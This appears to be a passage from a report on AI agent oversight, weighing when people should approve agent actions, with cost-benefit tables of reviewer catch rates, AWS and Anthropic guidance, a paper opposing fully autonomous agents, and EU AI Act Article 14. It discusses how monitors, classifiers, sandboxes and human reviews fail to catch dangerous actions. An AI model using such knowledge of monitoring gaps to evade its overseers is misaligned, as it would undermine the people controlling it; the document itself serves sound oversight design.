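The claim holds best for a system that can do serious harm quickly, cannot easily stop, works in varied conditions and used to have a competent person in charge. A driverless taxi in city traffic is a good example. The driver guarded well against dangers that nobody had listed, and the system that replaces the driver has to work almost every time. Design effort clearly rises, and a company can justify it only by spreading the cost over many cars or many years.

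The claim that autonomy raises design effort is weakest where mistakes are easy to reverse. An agent that renames files can work on a copy, which the user can delete if the names are wrong, so nobody has to foresee every way the renaming could fail. The claim is also weak where the person was approving actions without checking them, or where simple equipment can do better than a person, as with the automatic steam valve.

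Coding agents are somewhere in between. For ordinary changes, developers can rely on safeguards that someone else has built, and version control lets them undo most mistakes. Giving the same agent access to a company's payments or live database takes more design work. Its general skills still help, but somebody at the company has to work out which local facts matter, connect the agent to them and test what happens when they change.

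## Which decisions to keep with a person

A company that gives an agent access to its payments or live database can keep a few decisions with a person and leave the rest to software. A review is worthwhile if the harm it prevents outweighs the time it takes and the delay it causes. That depends on how much harm the action could do, how easily it can be undone, whether there is time to think, whether the reviewer sees independent evidence, and how often the reviewer has to answer.

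### Four tests

Only the harm that remains after repair counts. Deleting a database does little harm if the company can restore it within the hour, but nobody can take back customer records once a stranger has them.

The reviewer also has to be able to finish before the harm happens, and waiting must not itself be dangerous. A payment can usually wait until morning, but a driverless taxi at a traffic light that is out can't, as the backlog of requests in San Francisco showed. When there is no time to ask, people have to decide in advance by setting a rule or a limit.

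Independent evidence means information that doesn't come from the system under review. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that over 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. Someone who saw only the faulty system's output would have had much less reason to doubt it.

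After several recent serious outages on its shopping site, Amazon said that only one involved AI tools directly. It blamed an engineer who had acted on "inaccurate advice that an AI agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki", according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. The engineer was in the loop but got their information from the agent. Amazon then added reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes, which should help if the reviewers check the live system rather than rely on the same wiki.

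How often a decision comes up matters because each extra prompt can make the others less useful, as the falling catch rate in Anthropic's experiment suggests. Anthropic notes that permission prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often during other work.

Here is how the tests apply to four decisions, with rough guesses for the frequencies:

| Decision | Loss after any repair | Time to think | Independent evidence | How often | Who should decide |
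|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run a project's tests | Almost none | Plenty | Rarely needed | Hundreds of times a day | Software |
| Pay a new supplier | Up to the whole payment | Days | A call to the supplier | A few times a week | A person |
| Delete old customer records | Possibly large | Days | Staff who use the records | A few times a year | A person |
| Cross a junction with dark traffic lights | Possibly a life | Seconds | Little beyond the car's own sensors | Thousands of times in a power cut | Software, under rules people set in advance |

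### What a review is worth

We can put the tests into a simple calculation. Let p be the chance that an action is dangerous, L the loss if it runs, and c the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer stops and nothing else would. A review pays for itself if

pLc > cost of the review

Suppose 1 prompt in 10,000 is dangerous and the loss is $50,000, so the average prompt carries a risk worth $5. A reviewer who costs $100 an hour and spends 15 seconds on each prompt costs $0.42 a prompt. These values are invented, but the catch rates come from Anthropic's experiment:

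| Reviewer | Share of dangerous actions stopped (c) | Value per prompt if the loss is $50,000 | Value per prompt if the loss is $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tester | 13.6% | $0.68 | $68 |
| Tester after 50 or more prompts | 5% | $0.25 | $25 |
| Person added to an automated check | 0.57% (6 of 1,053) | $0.03 | $2.85 |

With a $50,000 loss, a tester must have a catch rate of about 8% to justify the $0.42 cost. The average tester exceeds that rate, but one who has already answered 50 prompts does not. At that loss, adding a person to an automated check returns $0.03 for every $0.42 spent. The loss would have to exceed about $730,000 for the addition to pay off.

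With a $5 million loss, even the least useful reviewer is worth far more than they cost. But this assumes that 1 prompt in 10,000 could cause a loss that large. If only 1 in a million could, each reviewer is worth the same as with a $50,000 loss.

The calculation leaves out the cost of refusing harmless actions. If the reviewer wrongly refuses 2% of prompts and each refusal wastes five minutes, the cost rises by about $0.17 a prompt, and the average tester's net value falls from $0.26 to about $0.10. The calculation also treats a 1% chance of losing $5 million as no worse than a certain loss of $50,000. A small company that would go bankrupt if it lost $5 million should pay more than $50,000 to avoid that risk.

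A company can do much better by asking less often and preparing the reviewer properly. Suppose software checks all 10,000 actions, and a person reviews only the 100 that touch live data or payments. The reviewer spends five minutes on each and sees the current state of the system as well as the command. Assume that these 100 include 80% of the dangerous actions the software misses, and that the reviewer catches half of those. For every 10,000 actions:

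| | A prompt for every action | 100 prepared reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's time | 42 hours | 8 hours |
| Cost of that time | $4,167 | $833 |
| Value if the loss is $50,000 | $285 | About $2,200 |
| Value if the loss is $5 million | $28,500 | About $220,000 |

Assuming that reviewers catch half is optimistic, because Anthropic's testers caught only about 5% of the commands that auto mode missed. At the smaller loss, the reviews would still pay for themselves if reviewers caught about 19%. Choosing the right 100 actions matters just as much. Even with a reviewer who caught half, the reviews would cost more than they saved if those 100 included less than about 30% of the dangerous actions that the software missed.

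### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

Mitchell and colleagues argued in a 2025 paper that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, which they define as agents that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. They examined how the risks and benefits for 14 values, including privacy, safety and truthfulness, change across five levels of agent. The levels range from a model whose output has no effect on what the program does next to one that creates and runs new code.

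"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" accepts that more autonomous agents can be more helpful and efficient. But it concludes that the risks to people grow as users give up control, and it finds no clear benefit in giving it up completely. Its most concrete argument is about security. At lower levels of autonomy, developers control which code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may create a breach that its developers didn't foresee.

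This scale ranks agents by what they can do, not by how closely people supervise them. A coding agent ranks at the top because it creates and runs new code, even if its user approves every command. An agent that pays invoices all night with a fixed set of tools ranks lower, though nobody is watching it. A sandbox is also a predefined constraint, so an unsupervised agent that can't get out of one arguably isn't fully autonomous by the scale's definition.

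The paper therefore makes a better case for limits outside the model than for having a person approve individual actions. It also lists risks without measuring how often human control prevents them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend clear boundaries, reliable ways to override an agent, and better methods for verifying that it stays within its limits. These measures are compatible with leaving many routine actions to software. They say artificial general intelligence, too, should always remain under some human control.

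### Leaving routine approvals to software

Anthropic would let software approve routine actions, but still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Its experiment supports using software for routine approvals, but didn't test how well people review production changes. The better argument for having a person review those changes is that the possible loss is large, which can justify using even a mediocre reviewer.

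Users have to apply this advice themselves, because auto mode doesn't ask for approval when it classifies a production change as safe. Anyone who wants to review such changes needs a rule that requires a person's approval.

Anthropic designed the auto mode classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. This keeps the decision with a person, and the extra step makes it harder to approve by reflex.

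### Amazon's case against relying on reviewers

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, said that "humans are not terribly consistent" in a June 2026 interview reported in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*. He compared reviewers to nurses who respond to every alarm on their first day but, after weeks of false alarms, miss a real emergency.

*Balancing speed and safety*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, calls human review "a secondary control, not a guarantee" because reviewers can miss things. It relies first on fixed checks, such as a scan that stops a release if the code contains a password. It still recommends that a person approve most pull requests and that a second person review security-sensitive changes.

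AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* (April 2026) also starts with a person making the final decision on actions that could change valuable production data, move money or send sensitive information externally. Amazon and Anthropic therefore largely agree about high-stakes actions.

AWS adds a method for reducing review over time, which starts with recording what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened. If the agent does well at one type of operation, people can review that type afterwards instead of in advance, and eventually stop reviewing it. They resume reviewing if the results get worse. Some limits stay in place however good the record is, because the possible consequences are unacceptable.

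It is sensible to decide separately for each kind of operation whether a person must approve it, but agreement between the agent and the reviewer is poor evidence for that decision. A reviewer who approves 97% of prompts by reflex will agree with almost any agent. Outcomes are better evidence but take a long time to collect. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 operations without a failure. At 50 operations a day, that is 600 days, and the company may have changed models several times by then.

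Brandwine also wants to separate responsibility from approval. Every agent at Amazon has its own identity, so the log shows that an agent acted on someone's behalf, not that the person acted directly. Whoever deployed the agent is still responsible if it causes an outage, which gives people a reason to be careful about what they let an agent do. This also avoids a problem AWS describes, in which a company overwhelms reviewers with requests and then holds them liable for what they approved.

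### Approving plans and boundaries

People can also make their decisions before the agent starts. AWS recommends that they review a written specification of what must change and what must stay the same. They can then focus on whether the specification solves the right problem, instead of reading every line of the resulting code.

Claude Code users reject plans far more often than permission prompts, which is some evidence that people take reviewing plans more seriously. Reviewing a plan can also take less time. A plan that covers 40 actions might take five minutes to read, while reviewing 40 separate prompts at 15 seconds each would take ten.

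The drawback is that an approved plan can become outdated, whereas limits stay valid longer. In the airline example, approving "buy a seat on flight A" costs the traveller $30 extra when the price rises. Approving "buy the cheapest seat, and pay no more than $230" lets the agent switch to flight B. Where possible, people should approve a goal and its limits, and software should check the current facts at each step.

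Jason Bloomberg, who runs an advisory firm, writes in SiliconANGLE's *Why 'human in the loop' falls short* (2026) that early human involvement is useful but not enough. He expects companies to keep pushing for faster agents and fewer staff until the controls fail. There are signs of that pressure in Claude Code, where the share of users with a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

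Bloomberg's remedy is to never let agents make decisions that directly affect the business. That seems too broad, because it would stop an agent from issuing a $10 refund even though the company could easily afford the occasional mistake.

### More code than people can read

AWS warns that coding agents produce code faster than people can review it, and says a single agent can open dozens of pull requests in an afternoon.

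Suppose an agent opens 36 pull requests in an afternoon and each takes 20 minutes to review carefully. Reviewing them all would take 12 hours, and an engineer who did nothing else for an eight-hour day would finish only 24.

Many of those pull requests may be tests or routine changes that need little attention. But if each engineer runs several agents, a company is unlikely to keep up just by hiring more reviewers or asking them to work faster. Companies have to choose which changes people read closely. AWS suggests matching the depth of review to the risk and placing one human approval after the security scans and another before the code goes live. An AI model can screen the changes first, preferably a different model from the one that wrote them.

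### What EU law requires

For some systems, the law will limit how far a company can go in removing people. The EU's AI Act has special requirements for high-risk systems, which include stand-alone systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. The requirements would probably apply to an agent that ranks job applicants but not to one that tidies up a shop's website.

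Under European Commission's *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The measures have to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider, which develops the system, can build them in or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

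- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. Having a person monitor the system may be enough, if they understand it and have time to stop it. Leaving a high-risk agent to run unwatched all night would probably be harder to justify. The article sets no minimum catch rate, so it is unclear whether someone who misses most dangerous actions provides effective oversight.

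*Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, examines the unusual step of writing automation bias into law and how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for it between providers and deployers. Being aware of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, some programmers trusted a passing test despite a warning about its limits.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Before the deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must verify it separately. If each missed 40% of false matches and their errors were unrelated, they would both miss only 16%. National or EU lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

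None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products such as medical devices, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

The amendment may also narrow the duties for some embedded systems. Its text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows several requirements, including those in Article 14, to be limited where product safety law already gives at least as much protection. The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and requirements this affects.
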